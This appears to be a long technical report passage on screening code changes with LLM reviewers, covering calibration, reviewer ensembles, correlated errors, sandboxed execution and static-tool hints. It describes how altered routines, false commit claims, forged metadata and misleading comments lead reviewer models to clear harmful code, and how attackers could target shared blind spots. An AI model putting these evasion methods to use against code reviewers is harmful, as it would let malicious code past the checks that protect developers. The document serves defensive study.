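Rathnasuriya and Yang trained a correctness estimator on the raw scores of code models. On defect prediction, it lowered Qwen-Coder's Brier score from 0.137 to 0.089. The original expected calibration error was only 0.023, and miscalibration can add at most about that much to the Brier score, so better calibration alone can't explain the fall of 0.048. The estimator must also separate right predictions from wrong ones better than the raw scores did, an improvement that temperature scaling can't make for a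 two-way verdict.

No known study has trained a detector on reviewer errors caused by altered routines or false claims. As with retraining, a fair test would need routines and claims that were not in the training data, and it should also let an attacker adapt to the detector. The detector will also be confidently wrong in some cases, as the reviewer is.

### What calibration costs

The first requirement is labelled data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of cleared changes are harmful, an operator would have to inspect 299 randomly chosen ones and find none harmful, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The labels must also have a lower error rate than the one they are meant to measure. Liu and Gao recount that earlier vulnerability detectors did far worse in realistic tests than on their original benchmarks, and that the makers of a later dataset, PrimeVul, had to deal with wrong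 labels and duplicated functions. Functions that appear in both the calibration and test data can make a score look more reliable than it is.

Repeated runs multiply the cost of a review. If each of the 16 runs that Tan and colleagues used cost as much as an average Cloudflare review ($1.19), reviewing one change would cost about $19. Some robust conformal methods also need many runs per input, although *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) describes one that needs a single run.

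When a model abstains, someone else has to review the change. For example, a pipeline that screens 10,000 changes a week at 80% coverage would leave 2,000 for human review, which would take about 167 hours a week at five minutes each. Flagged cases need review too. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026), more than half the flags were wrong in 51% of the configurations tested, and over 80% of the models' explanations needed high or critical effort from an analyst to clean up. An attacker could add to this work by submitting many changes that the model is unsure about.

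An operator also has to refit T or τ whenever the model or prompt changes. The Python study found that the F1 score of the same LLM could differ by as much as 1.0, the full range of the scale, between configurations. Calibration can become outdated even with the same model and prompt, because the kinds of code that arrive change over time. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes a method that detects such drift and adapts to it as new data arrive.

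Undetected attacks can corrupt continual recalibration. If nobody discovers that a cleared change was harmful, the operator may record the "safe" verdict as correct. The next calibration would then count the attacker's success as evidence that the reviewer's confidence is justified.

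## Ensembles of reviewers

A model's confidence can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, but a second model may not make the same mistake. An ensemble gives the same code change to several reviewers and combines their verdicts by a rule. How well the ensemble resists a confidence-exploiting attack depends on that rule and on how often the attack misleads all the reviewers at once.

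### Decision rules

The any-flag rule blocks a change if at least one reviewer flags it, a majority rule if more than half do, and a unanimity rule only if all do. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of harmful changes and flags 5% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent, so one reviewer's error doesn't affect the probability of another's.

| Rule | Harmful changes missed | Harmless changes flagged |
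|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% |
| Any flag | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Unanimity | 48.8% | 0.01% |

The any-flag rule clears a harmless change only if all three reviewers clear it, which happens 0.95³ = 85.7% of the time, so it flags the other 14.3%. Majority voting improves both rates here only because each reviewer is right more often than not, and it makes the result worse when reviewers are usually wrong.

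The rule also determines how many reviewers an attacker has to mislead. Under unanimity, one is enough. With three reviewers, it takes two under a majority rule and all three under the any-flag rule.

A pipeline can also accept a change that all reviewers clear, block one that all flag, and escalate the rest to a closer check. In the illustration, it escalates 48% of harmful changes and about 14% of harmless ones. Datadog's two-stage design escalates a change only if the first model finds it suspicious, whereas this pipeline escalates a change that one reviewer confidently misjudges whenever another reviewer disagrees. The 0.8% of harmful changes that all three reviewers clear are still accepted.

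### Shared blind spots

It is optimistic to assume that reviewers' misses are independent. Suppose instead that all reviewers miss the same 4% of harmful changes, and that each independently misses one in six of the others. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but three of them under the any-flag rule now miss 4.4%, compared with 0.8% if all their misses were independent. Ten reviewers still miss 4%. An attacker who learns which changes all the reviewers miss can get those changes through, however many reviewers the operator adds.

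*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) defines β as the rate at which every model is wrong on the same question. Any method that returns one of the models' answers, such as a vote, can be at most 1 − β accurate. Measured on harmful changes alone, β is exactly the miss rate of the any-flag rule, which flags a change if at least one model flags it.

Researchers more often report how strongly the errors of two models correlate, but Chen proves that these pairwise correlations can't determine β for three or more models. Suppose three reviewers each miss half of all harmful changes, and the changes are divided into four equal groups. In one arrangement, nobody misses the first group and a different pair of reviewers misses each of the other three, so β is 0. In another, all three reviewers miss the first group and a different single reviewer misses each of the others, so β is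 25%. The pairwise correlations are identical, because any two reviewers miss a quarter of the changes together in both arrangements.

### What the altered routines imply

The accuracies that Bernstein and colleagues report for altered routines leave the same gap. GPT-4o predicted 8.9% of the outputs correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 17.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 24.1%. The chance that at least one of them is right depends on how their correct answers overlap:

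complete overlap: 24.1%

no overlap: 8.9% + 17.1% + 24.1% = 50.1%

independence: 1 − (0.911 × 0.829 × 0.759) = 42.7%

With complete overlap, Gemini is right whenever either of the other models is, so they add nothing. Only the joint results, a record of which models were right on each prediction, would show the true figure. Bernstein and colleagues say that the three models misread the translated routines in similar ways, which suggests a figure below 42.7%. Even with no overlap, the three models would all be wrong on about half of the predictions.

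One correct answer helps only if the decision rule selects it. A majority vote needs at least two correct models, which would happen 7.1% of the time if the models' errors were independent and at most 25.1% of the time however their errors overlapped. Voting would therefore probably do worse than Gemini alone, and could hardly do better. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

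Escalating disagreements would keep a lone correct answer from being outvoted, but disagreement may not distinguish altered code from ordinary code well. If the models' errors are independent and those misled by a routine give the same wrong output, they would disagree on about 42% of the altered programs and, because of ordinary mistakes, on about 36% of the programs with unaltered routines. These percentages are for predicted outputs, not screening verdicts, so an operator would have to measure disagreement on harmless changes before relying on it as a warning.

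### How often current models fail together

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the problems, whereas the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Any three of these models would all fail on at least the same 17 problems, so a smaller ensemble drawn from them can't have a lower rate. On programming tasks graded by running the code, β was 7.9%.

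β also depends on the format of the answer. On graduate-level science questions, it reached 12.7% when the models had to write their own answers and was lower when they could choose from a list, because some model is then likely to pick the right option by luck. A lucky guess is even more likely when the only options are "safe" and "vulnerable", so a test of an ensemble should check whether a model that flags code also identifies the real flaw.

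In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. This measure is no use for safe-or-vulnerable verdicts, where two wrong reviewers always agree, but the trend is a reason to doubt that better models will fail in more varied ways.

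*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It reports that human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the correlation between the models is specific to forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong.

The evidence from code is thinner but supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) reports four classes of vulnerability that all three tested models consistently missed, including bugs in business logic and bugs that exhaust a system's resources. In *QuiLL* (2025), the models largely detected the same known vulnerabilities, and the weaker ones did well only on a smaller subset of them. This is close to complete overlap, where adding a weaker model gains almost nothing.

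*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which argues for specialised security models, likewise found vulnerable samples that every model missed and harmless samples that every model flagged. Among the recent general models it tested, Codex 5.3 flagged 15.3% of the harmless samples, Gemini 3.1 Pro 27.8% and Opus 4.7 36.1%. Combining the three under the any-flag rule would flag between 36.1% and 79.2% of the harmless samples, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. Opus alone missed 9% of the vulnerable samples, so adding the other two could lower the miss rate by at most nine percentage points.

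### Ensembles tested on vulnerable code

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured what ensembles add to vulnerability detection, and none of them tested deceptive inputs.

Zibaeirad and Vieira (2025), in *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, combined ten open models and tested them on Linux kernel vulnerabilities, using the code from before and after each repair. They varied the share of models required to flag the code, from 30% to 80%.

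*Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three ensemble methods using five models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. Bagging trains copies of one model on random samples of the data and combines their answers by vote. Boosting trains copies in sequence, giving more weight to the examples that earlier copies got wrong. Stacking trains another program to combine the answers of different models.

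The third study, *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* by Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026), used small, older models on C and C++ functions from a dataset called MegaVul. One model took the source code as input, one took a syntax tree, which shows the code's grammatical structure, and one took a control-flow graph, which shows the order in which parts of the code can run.

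The table compares these ensembles with a single reviewer. The single-reviewer figures are the average of the ten models for Zibaeirad and Vieira, the results of StarCoder2-15B for Sun and colleagues, and the results of the source-code model for Grasso and colleagues. The false-alarm rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Study and code | Rule | Detection, single | Detection, ensemble | False alarms, single | False alarms, ensemble |
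|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zibaeirad and Vieira, single functions | 6 of 10 votes | 53% | 58% | 57% | 38% |
| Zibaeirad and Vieira, several files | 6 of 10 votes | 64% | 82% | 64% | 62% |
| Sun and colleagues, Devign | Stacking | 66% | 70% | 42% | 43% |
| Sun and colleagues, ReVeal | Stacking | 31% | 27% | 5% | 4% |
| Sun and colleagues, ReVeal | Boosting | 31% | 43% | 5% | 8% |
| Grasso and colleagues, MegaVul | Majority | 74% | 75% | 29% | 25% |
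| Grasso and colleagues, MegaVul | Source-code model, or both others | 74% | 79% | 29% | 24% |

The largest gains are the least certain. The members of Zibaeirad and Vieira's ensemble were on average no better than a coin toss, and at six votes the ensemble beat their average accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points. But at seven votes, with the same prompts, the ensemble gave 292 correct answers while its members averaged 301. A difference of one vote shouldn't normally turn a slight loss into a gain that large, so the result needs an independent check.

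The last row also has a problem. Grasso and colleagues' preferred rule flags a function if the source-code model does, or if the other two both do. It therefore repeats every false alarm the source-code model raises and can't raise fewer. But the published figures imply that it did, by a margin too large for rounding to explain, so they can't all describe the same models on the same test set. The smaller gain from majority voting, about two points on each published measure, doesn't have this problem.

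Sun and colleagues tested ensembles on two datasets, and fewer methods helped on the one where vulnerable code was rarer. Devign has almost as many vulnerable functions as safe ones, and most of the methods helped a little. In ReVeal, only about a tenth of the functions are vulnerable, which is closer to the mix in screening. Only boosting clearly helped there, while bagging and stacking generally lowered F1.

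Sun and colleagues compared five training stages of CodeLlama-13B, and their results suggest why voting has little effect on such data. The five models disagreed on 1,683 of 2,732 Devign samples but only 243 of 2,274 from ReVeal. On ReVeal the models are heavily biased towards "safe", and a vote can't correct an error that every member makes. Boosting trains later copies to focus on the vulnerable functions that earlier ones missed. It found more vulnerable functions but also raised more false alarms.

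In *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined five trained models to check 108 smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Each model could name up to five suspected flaws. The best voting method listed the real flaw in 60% of contracts, compared with 56% for the best single model, a difference of about four contracts. All the contracts were vulnerable, so the study has no false-alarm rate.

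Yuan and colleagues also found that voting diluted correct answers given by a minority of models. A weighted vote ranked the correct flaw first in only 9% of contracts, compared with 39% for the best single model. Access control flaws remained hard for both the ensemble and the best single model.

A minority flag doesn't always reflect insight, though. Zibaeirad and Vieira describe a kernel vulnerability where two of the ten models flagged the vulnerable version, too few to meet the voting threshold. Both models also flagged the repaired version, so their correct flags were not evidence that either had understood the flaw.

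Hu and Su ran the closest test with misleading inputs, combining four models to answer multiple-choice questions. No one has yet published a comparable test for code screening, with joint results for several current reviewers judging the same altered routines and false claims.

### Making reviewers fail differently

Using models from different companies reduces the correlation between their errors only modestly. On a mix of general questions, Chen found that errors correlated at 0.53 on average between models of the same family and 0.46 between models of different families. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a larger gap, 0.67 against 0.53, for 17 models that answer questions about images, but those 17 models were still worth fewer than three independent voters.

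Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that the models differ, either. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly stated relationship.

If abstraction bias comes from seeing the same routines many times, varying the training data could address it more directly. Bagging varies the data only weakly, because random samples of one dataset contain much the same familiar code. A reviewer trained on altered routines would probably differ in a more useful way, though this remains untried. Boosting is a precedent for training one reviewer on another's mistakes.

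Giving reviewers different prompts is easy but can leave the underlying error uncorrected. The warning that Bernstein and colleagues tried didn't raise average accuracy, so a warned copy of a model would probably add little to an unwarned one. But identical prompts can cause reviewers to miss the same bugs. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* suggests that the three models did so partly because their prompt concentrated on authorisation flaws.

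The most useful difference between reviewers for resisting false claims is what each can read. The code-only first review described earlier reads none of the accompanying claims, and the any-flag rule keeps its flags even if false assurances mislead the other reviewers. A reviewer that reads the claims but resists them well can also help. In tests by Shahriar and colleagues, forged metadata reversed only 16% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct flags, so any-flag ensembles that included Claude would keep at least 84% of those flags, however easily the other reviewers were misled.

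Models in an ensemble can have different roles. In GPTLens, which Yuan and colleagues describe, auditor models propose vulnerabilities and a critic model removes likely false alarms. The critic can lower the false-alarm rate, but it can't catch a vulnerability that every auditor missed, and it may discard a correct finding.

Grasso and colleagues found that models working from different representations of the code had different strengths. The source-code model did best on memory errors and unchecked input, the control-flow model on resource management and concurrency, and the syntax-tree model on error handling and logic.

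Altered routines are a harder case. The vowel test with the missing "u" has the same control flow as the correct one, so a control-flow graph doesn't help distinguish them. Grasso and colleagues also tried representations without names or literal values, which would remove the list of vowels and make the two versions look identical. A full syntax tree keeps the list, but the model still has to read it to notice the missing "u".

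### Debate among reviewers

In a debate, reviewers read each other's reasoning and can change their verdicts. If one reviewer notices the missing "u", it can point this out, and the others can confirm it by reading nine characters. This gives a correct minority a way to change the outcome that voting does not provide.

It can also spread errors. A reviewer that sees another's verdict may anchor on it, as some models did on false scan results. A fluent explanation of what a vowel test normally does could reassure a reviewer in the same way. Once one reviewer has accepted another's explanation, their agreement no longer counts as two independent checks.

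A judge model that settles the debate can make the same mistakes as the debaters. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers and found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. This happened because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

Yuan and colleagues report that LLM-SmartAudit, in which specialised models discuss a smart contract and check each other's findings, clearly outperformed traditional tools. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of discussion from that of using several models. A fair test would run the same models with and without discussion, using the same number of calls, on code that misleads most of them. No known study has done this for code screening.

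Until someone does, it is safer to record every reviewer's verdict before any discussion. The discussion can then add flags but, like metadata, should remove a flag only if the pipeline confirms the fact used to dismiss it.

### What ensembles cost

Three reviewers need three model calls per change. Doutre and colleagues' figures for their stronger model imply a cost of 19 cents per median npm package, so three calls would cost 57 cents. A debate in which three reviewers each give an opening verdict and then take part in two rounds of discussion needs nine calls, or $1.71. The debate would actually cost more than that, because each later call also includes the other reviewers' text.

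Reviewers can run in parallel, but the pipeline has to wait for the slowest one. If three reviewers each take more than five minutes on 5% of changes, and their delays are independent, the pipeline waits more than five minutes on 14.3% of changes. Debate rounds have to run one after another, so their delays add up.

Checking false alarms can cost more than the model calls. At the 5% false-alarm rates used in the illustration, the any-flag rule would raise about 1,430 false alerts on 10,000 harmless changes a week, compared with 500 for a single reviewer. At five minutes each, the extra alerts would take about 77 hours a week to check.

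Each additional reviewer adds maintenance, because every model has its own prompt, settings and updates. Bagging and boosting also require the operator to train several copies. When a supplier updates one model, its errors may overlap differently with those of the other models, so the operator has to retest the whole ensemble and record the models' verdicts together.

Such a test can be cheap. Chen's main measurements across the 67 models cost about $111 in model calls. Labelled examples are harder to get. The earlier figure of 299 error-free examples for a 1% limit also applies to joint misses, but here every example must be harmful. Even then, the result covers only attacks like those in the sample, and an adaptive attacker would look for changes that all the reviewers miss.

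## Static tools and mandatory dynamic checks

Every reviewer in an ensemble judges code by reading it, so one deceptive change can mislead them all. Static analysis and dynamic checks are also sometimes wrong, but for different reasons. Running the vowel test on the letter "u" returns False, no matter how familiar the routine looks or how the commit message describes it.

A static rule has the same advantage if it examines only the code, but some detectors that use no LLM still rely on the publisher's description of the package. *DONAPI* (2024), a paper on an npm malware detector, reports that two rival detectors depend heavily on package.json, the file that contains this description. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) warns that plausible metadata written by LLMs makes static detectors increasingly easy to mislead.

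### A dynamic check step by step

OpenSSF Package Analysis, which flagged an early version of the npm package posing as a style checker, routinely runs code. According to the *Package Analysis* project page, it watches the registries for new packages and queues each one for a worker machine.

The worker has to build the package, which means installing it and its dependencies. It does this in gVisor, a sandbox that isolates the package from the rest of the machine.

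The next step is to run the package. *Pack-A-Mal* (2025) describes how Package Analysis installs it, imports it into a program and executes it. To check a code change, a pipeline would also have to call the changed functions with chosen inputs.

During the run, the worker records network traffic and system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system). These records show which files the package opened, which commands it ran and which addresses it contacted.

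The record is not a verdict. *Towards Classifying Benign And Malicious Packages Using Machine Learning* (2025) points out that Package Analysis produces raw results, and that deciding whether a package is malicious takes further work. One way to decide is to compare the record with what the reviewer model predicted. Before the run, the model lists the files, commands and addresses it expects, and the output for each test input. An ordinary program then looks for differences. For a piece of code S and an input x, there is a mismatch when

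run(S, x) ≠ M(S, x)

where M is the model's prediction. A model that believed the npm package was a style checker would predict no outgoing connection, and the record would show one. The contributor's description can also serve as a prediction, so a false claim gives the check something to contradict.

The results of Bernstein and colleagues give a rough idea of how well this comparison could work. Their models predicted the wrong output for 83.3% of the Python programs with an altered routine and 13.7% of those with an unaltered one. These would have been the detection and false-alarm rates of a pipeline that ran the programs and flagged every mismatch. The pipeline would have missed the other 16.7% of altered programs, but the models had predicted the output of those correctly, so the alteration hadn't misled them.

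A false-alarm rate of 13.7% is too high for screening, although models that make fewer ordinary mistakes would lower it. The comparison also works only if an input triggers the altered behaviour and the model's prediction is specific. If a model always predicts that a package "may use the network", no connection can contradict that prediction.

### Why every change has to run

A pipeline could save time by running only the changes the model is least sure about. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 changes are deceptive, that the model is confident about 18 of those 20, and that running a deceptive change exposes it 60% of the time.

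| Changes the pipeline runs | Deceptive changes reached | Deceptive changes found |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 least certain | At most 2 | At most 1.2 on average |
| A random 1,000 | 2 on average | 1.2 on average |
| All 10,000 | 20 | 12 on average |

Selecting changes by confidence does no better here than selecting at random, and it gets worse as the attacker improves. If the model becomes confident about all 20 deceptive changes, running the 1,000 changes it is least certain about will miss all of them. A random 1,000 would still include two on average, because the attacker can't influence which changes are picked. A team that can't run everything could split its capacity between changes the model is uncertain about, to find ordinary mistakes, and changes picked at random.

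However, random selection is a weak deterrent. Each deceptive change has a 6% chance of being exposed (10% × 60%). If these chances are independent, an attacker would have to submit 12 deceptive changes before exposure became more likely than not.

A mandatory check also takes the decision to run code away from the model. The coding assistants that Bernstein and colleagues tested could have run the code, but their confidence in the familiar routine kept them from recognizing the need to. In CHASE, Toda and Mori's system, a supervising model plans the investigation of each package and revises the plan as results arrive. In one example, it dropped a planned analysis of a command that it considered unnecessary. The system still correctly identified the package as malicious, but a misled model could drop the step that would have corrected it.

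Google (2022) describes Package Analysis as a project that performs dynamic analysis of all packages uploaded to popular open-source repositories.

### What a run misses

Running code shows only what it does during that run. *Lexo* (Lamprou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on event-stream, a JavaScript library with over three million downloads a week. The malicious code acted only inside one Bitcoin wallet. When the researchers ran a reimplementation of the malicious component on 13 generated inputs, they covered 74% of its code but never triggered the attack.

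Covering every line isn't enough either. The vowel test has a single line of logic, so one call with the letter "a" covers all of it and returns the right answer.

Malicious packages often act early, which helps the defender. Toda and Mori cite a study in which 87.6% of them ran their harmful code on installation or import. A check that only installs and imports each package would not trigger the harmful code in the other 12.4%. That share could grow if attackers learned that registries ran only those two steps.

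Vulnerable code is harder to expose than malware because it may do nothing harmful until somebody exploits it. If a change deletes a permission check, a normal run by an authorised user looks the same as before. To catch this, the pipeline has to try the forbidden action as a user without permission, so someone has to know to test for it.

Results can also depend on when and where a package is run. The DONAPI detector missed 97 of 1,159 malicious packages, partly because some relied on servers that had since gone offline, so the record of their behaviour was incomplete. Its developers had also found packages in public collections whose malicious behaviour did not start on installation or import, and they reviewed the collections by hand before choosing the 1,159. The 91.6% detection rate may therefore not apply to packages that act later.

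Some code can't run in a sandbox because it needs a database, a paid service or hardware that the sandbox lacks. In a test of DONAPI on 6,766 packages, 376 (5.6%) ended in errors such as missing dependencies or an unsupported environment. *DONAPI* argues that a package that fails in this way can't attack its victim either. That is true of code with a syntax error, but other packages that fail in the sandbox may still work on a developer's machine. A pipeline should therefore treat a failed run as a missing result, just as it should treat a model's refusal.

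### Tests, fuzzing and symbolic execution

The methods for choosing inputs differ in how much they cover and what they cost.

| Method | How it chooses inputs | Coverage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | A developer or model writes them | The cases the writer thought of | Writing and updating the tests |
| Fuzzing | A program generates inputs in bulk, often keeping those that reach new code | Many ordinary paths, but few that need one exact value | Machine time, and code to connect the fuzzer to the program |
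| Symbolic execution | A solver works out inputs from the conditions along each path | Paths that need exact values, if the solver can handle the conditions | Computing time, which can grow steeply with the number of paths |

Suppose a fault appears only for one value of a 32-bit number. A test will find it only if whoever wrote it thought of that value. Purely random fuzzing has about 4.3 billion values to try, which takes up to five days at an illustrative 10,000 runs per second. With symbolic execution, a solver can calculate the value directly from the condition in the code. But symbolic execution may stall on a large program with many branches, or one that calls outside services, where fuzzing can continue.

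Lamprou and colleagues evaluated model-written tests on 147 small components. The tests covered 93% of the code on average, with about 32 inputs per component. Generating and recording them took an average of 826 seconds (nearly 14 minutes).

All of these methods also need a way to recognise a wrong result. A fuzzer usually looks for crashes, and the vowel test doesn't crash when it returns False for "u". The check needs a trusted version P to compare with the submitted version P′. It can then search for an input x where

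P(x) ≠ P′(x)

A misled model can help find the trusted version. If it confidently identifies a routine as a vowel test, the pipeline can take a standard vowel test from a library and run both on all 52 upper- and lower-case letters. The results differ only for "u", which a random sample of 20 letters, with repeats allowed, would include about 32% of the time.

This would use the model's confidence in the routine's identity to check the routine, though nobody appears to have tested the idea on altered routines. It would produce false alarms when a developer has a good reason to depart from the standard version, for instance by counting "y" as a vowel. Bernstein and colleagues also expect other kinds of deceptive code that are spread over several parts of a program and may be harder for symbolic tools to detect.

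### Static findings as hints for the model

Static tools can also point the reviewer model to possible vulnerabilities. Thornton ran static tools on his vulnerable programs, added their findings to the prompt and asked the model to verify each one. Four commercial models detected 96.9% of the vulnerabilities this way, the best result among the defences he tested. They also caught 27 of 57 vulnerabilities (47%) that they had missed when the code had misleading comments and no defence was used. This method needs only one model call per review.

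Thornton's explanation is that the model no longer has to find the flaw, only check a specific claim, which the general warning about altered routines did not provide.

However, static tools could detect every vulnerability in Thornton's set, so a pipeline that blocked any program with a static finding should have caught them all without a model. The model is needed to dismiss false findings, and Thornton had no harmless programs on which to measure how well it does this.

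The improvement is also smaller than the 96.9% suggests. That figure seems to come from the same relatively easy mix of programs as his other defence results. On that mix, the models detected 93.2% with the comments removed and no static findings, so the findings added less than four points. DeepSeek Chat gained most, from 89.0% to 96.6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 96.9% to 97.2%.

The 57 earlier misses also don't match the main experiment, whose published rates imply about 27 misses for the same four models under those conditions. Thornton doesn't explain the difference, so the 47% is uncertain.

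Thornton also used about 30 text rules to search the comments for suspicious claims and warned the model about any matches. The warnings recovered none of the 57 misses. He concludes that the comments had not caused those misses, so a warning about comments couldn't correct them.

Static tools did much worse in another test. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) asked ten open models to complete 700 web-programming tasks each, with an insecure instruction in the surrounding code. Depending on the model, 77% to 92% of the outputs were vulnerable. They then measured how many of these outputs various screens would have blocked.

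| Screen | Vulnerable outputs caught |
|---|---|
| Bandit, a static analyser for Python | 21.4% |
| Taint analysis, which traces user input to dangerous operations | 32.1% |
| Phi-3, a small LLM acting as judge | 71.0% |
| All three together | 78.4% |

No single screen was enough, and the three together still missed more than a fifth of the outputs. The static tools caught about a quarter of the outputs that Phi-3 missed (7.4 of 29.0 percentage points). If the screens' errors had been independent, the three together would have caught about 85%, so their misses overlapped more than chance would predict.

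These figures involve no human judgement. Munir and colleagues used five detectors, including the three screens being tested, to label outputs as vulnerable. When all three screens missed an output, its label therefore seems to have come from the other two detectors, a set of handwritten patterns and a search for exposed passwords and keys, and some of those labels may be wrong. Leaving the tested screens out of the labelling lowered the results by at most four points.

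The study tested newly generated code, not code written to mislead a reviewer, and its judge was much weaker than current commercial models. It still shows how much Thornton's choice of programs matters, because Bandit, one of the tools he used to confirm that all his vulnerabilities were detectable, caught barely one in five in this study.

### Is it too slow to run everything?

Bernstein and colleagues object that dynamic checks and symbolic execution take away the speed, scale and easy deployment that make LLMs attractive for code analysis. Running code requires a prepared environment, valid inputs and often extra code to reach the relevant parts. If every verdict needs such a check, they argue, the pipeline becomes a conventional analysis system with the usual drawbacks.

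They give no measurements, but other researchers' choices offer some support. *A Large-scale Fine-grained Analysis of Packages in Open-Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) ran only 4,451 packages because each one had to be downloaded, unpacked, executed in a sandbox and logged. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) used 20 workstations to analyse the more than 1.3 million packages in three registries.

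The DONAPI detector processed 15,479 npm packages in 21 hours and 49 minutes, after a static stage had reduced the number it needed to execute to 4,571. At that speed it could handle about 17,000 packages a day, slightly more than the average of 16,100 that npm received daily at the time.

Those figures also give a rough estimate of the computing power needed to run every package. Even if execution took up all the time, running 15,479 packages instead of 4,571 would take about 3.4 times as long, assuming the skipped packages take no longer to run than the others. A registry would then need up to about 3.4 times the computing power, which is a real expense but doesn't make the check impractical.

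Individual runs can be slow. DONAPI stops each run after ten minutes, which was long enough for nearly 89% of packages in a test of 15,000. A mandatory check therefore needs a rule for packages that take longer, such as requiring an extended run or a human review.

LLM screening isn't always faster. CHASE takes a median of 4.5 minutes per package on a server with one high-end graphics processor, and Cloudflare's reviews take a median of 3 minutes 39 seconds. Toda and Mori, who developed CHASE, rejected commercial models as too expensive for agents that analyse packages at PyPI's scale, and ran smaller models on their own hardware. CHASE caught 98.4% of 500 malicious packages and wrongly flagged 0.08% of 2,500 harmless ones. It had tools to decrypt hidden code and run fragments in a sandbox, so those results don't come from reading code alone.

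For a company that screens 10,000 changes a week, executing each one for ten minutes would keep about ten machines running around the clock. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per machine-hour, that costs about $167 a week, compared with $11,900 for the same number of reviews at Cloudflare's average of $1.19. The code can run while the model reads it, so execution lengthens a review only by the time it continues after the model has finished.

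This calculation leaves out the engineering work, which may be the larger cost. Somebody has to build an environment where each project can run, supply test data, and repair the setup when it breaks. Companies that already build and test every change automatically have done much of this work and can add monitoring to their existing setup. A company that screens packages from strangers starts with less of this in place, but it can install and import a package without knowing much about what the package does.

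Package Analysis identified more than 200 malicious packages in one month, according to *Introducing Package Analysis* (Brown and Wheeler, 2022). Most contained a simple, undisguised script that ran on installation, and many probably came from security researchers looking for rewards. The project shows that routine execution is feasible across large registries, but these packages were easy to detect, and the project page gives no running times or costs.

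The objection is strongest for symbolic execution of whole programs and for code fragments that nobody can run. It is much weaker for the short, familiar routines in the experiments by Bernstein and colleagues. A routine with few lines and branches is easy for a solver to explore, and often small enough to test thoroughly.

### Rebuilding a component from its behaviour

A company can also replace a component instead of judging it. Lamprou and colleagues' system, Lexo, writes a new version from a record of what the original returns.

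Lexo first has an LLM read the original source code and propose inputs. It runs the component on them in isolation and records each input with its output. If the inputs don't exercise all of the code, Lexo asks for more, up to three rounds in total. An LLM then receives only these pairs and the component's name, describes an algorithm in words and writes a new component. The LLM doesn't see the original code at this step, so it can't copy anything malicious from it. Lexo accepts the new component only if it reproduces every recorded pair and passes the original developers' tests, if there are any.

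A record of returned values can't represent an action such as sending a password to a server. When Lamprou and colleagues applied Lexo to ten components, some from real attacks and some they had made themselves, the new versions contained none of the malicious or vulnerable behaviour. In one component, a function that had sent out the machine's environment variables did nothing in the new version.

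With GPT-5 mini as its model, Lexo rebuilt 86 of 147 harmless components correctly and rejected the other 61. A run took 1,877 seconds on average, about 31 minutes, and cost less than $0.10.

Eighteen of the rejected components had reproduced every recorded pair but failed the developers' tests. Without those tests, Lexo would have accepted these 18 along with the 86 correct ones, so about one in six accepted components would have been wrong.

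Lexo handles only functions, typically of about 150 lines or fewer, that turn inputs into outputs. It rejects components that need files, the network or the system clock, which rules out much of the software a company installs. Each new release would also have to go through the process again.

Lexo doesn't reliably protect against altered return values either. If the generated inputs for the vowel test include "u", Lexo records the wrong answer and reproduces it. If they don't, the LLM may write an ordinary vowel test and accidentally fix the fault.

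### When the model explains a warning away

A correct warning doesn't help if the reviewer model dismisses it. A model that thinks it recognises a routine can attribute any warning about it to a mistake by the tool. In Thornton's test, the models still missed 30 of the 57 earlier cases after receiving the static findings. He doesn't say why, and some of those findings may not have named the relevant flaw.

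In the illustration of 10,000 changes, running everything exposed 12 deceptive changes. If the model acted on correct warnings only as often as in those 57 cases, the pipeline would block fewer than six of the 12.

More generally, suppose the tool detects a share D of harmful changes and flags a share F of harmless ones, and that the model dismisses a share w of the correct warnings and v of the false ones. The two rules then give

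model decides: detection D × (1 − w), false alarms F × (1 − v)

tool blocks by itself: detection D, false alarms F

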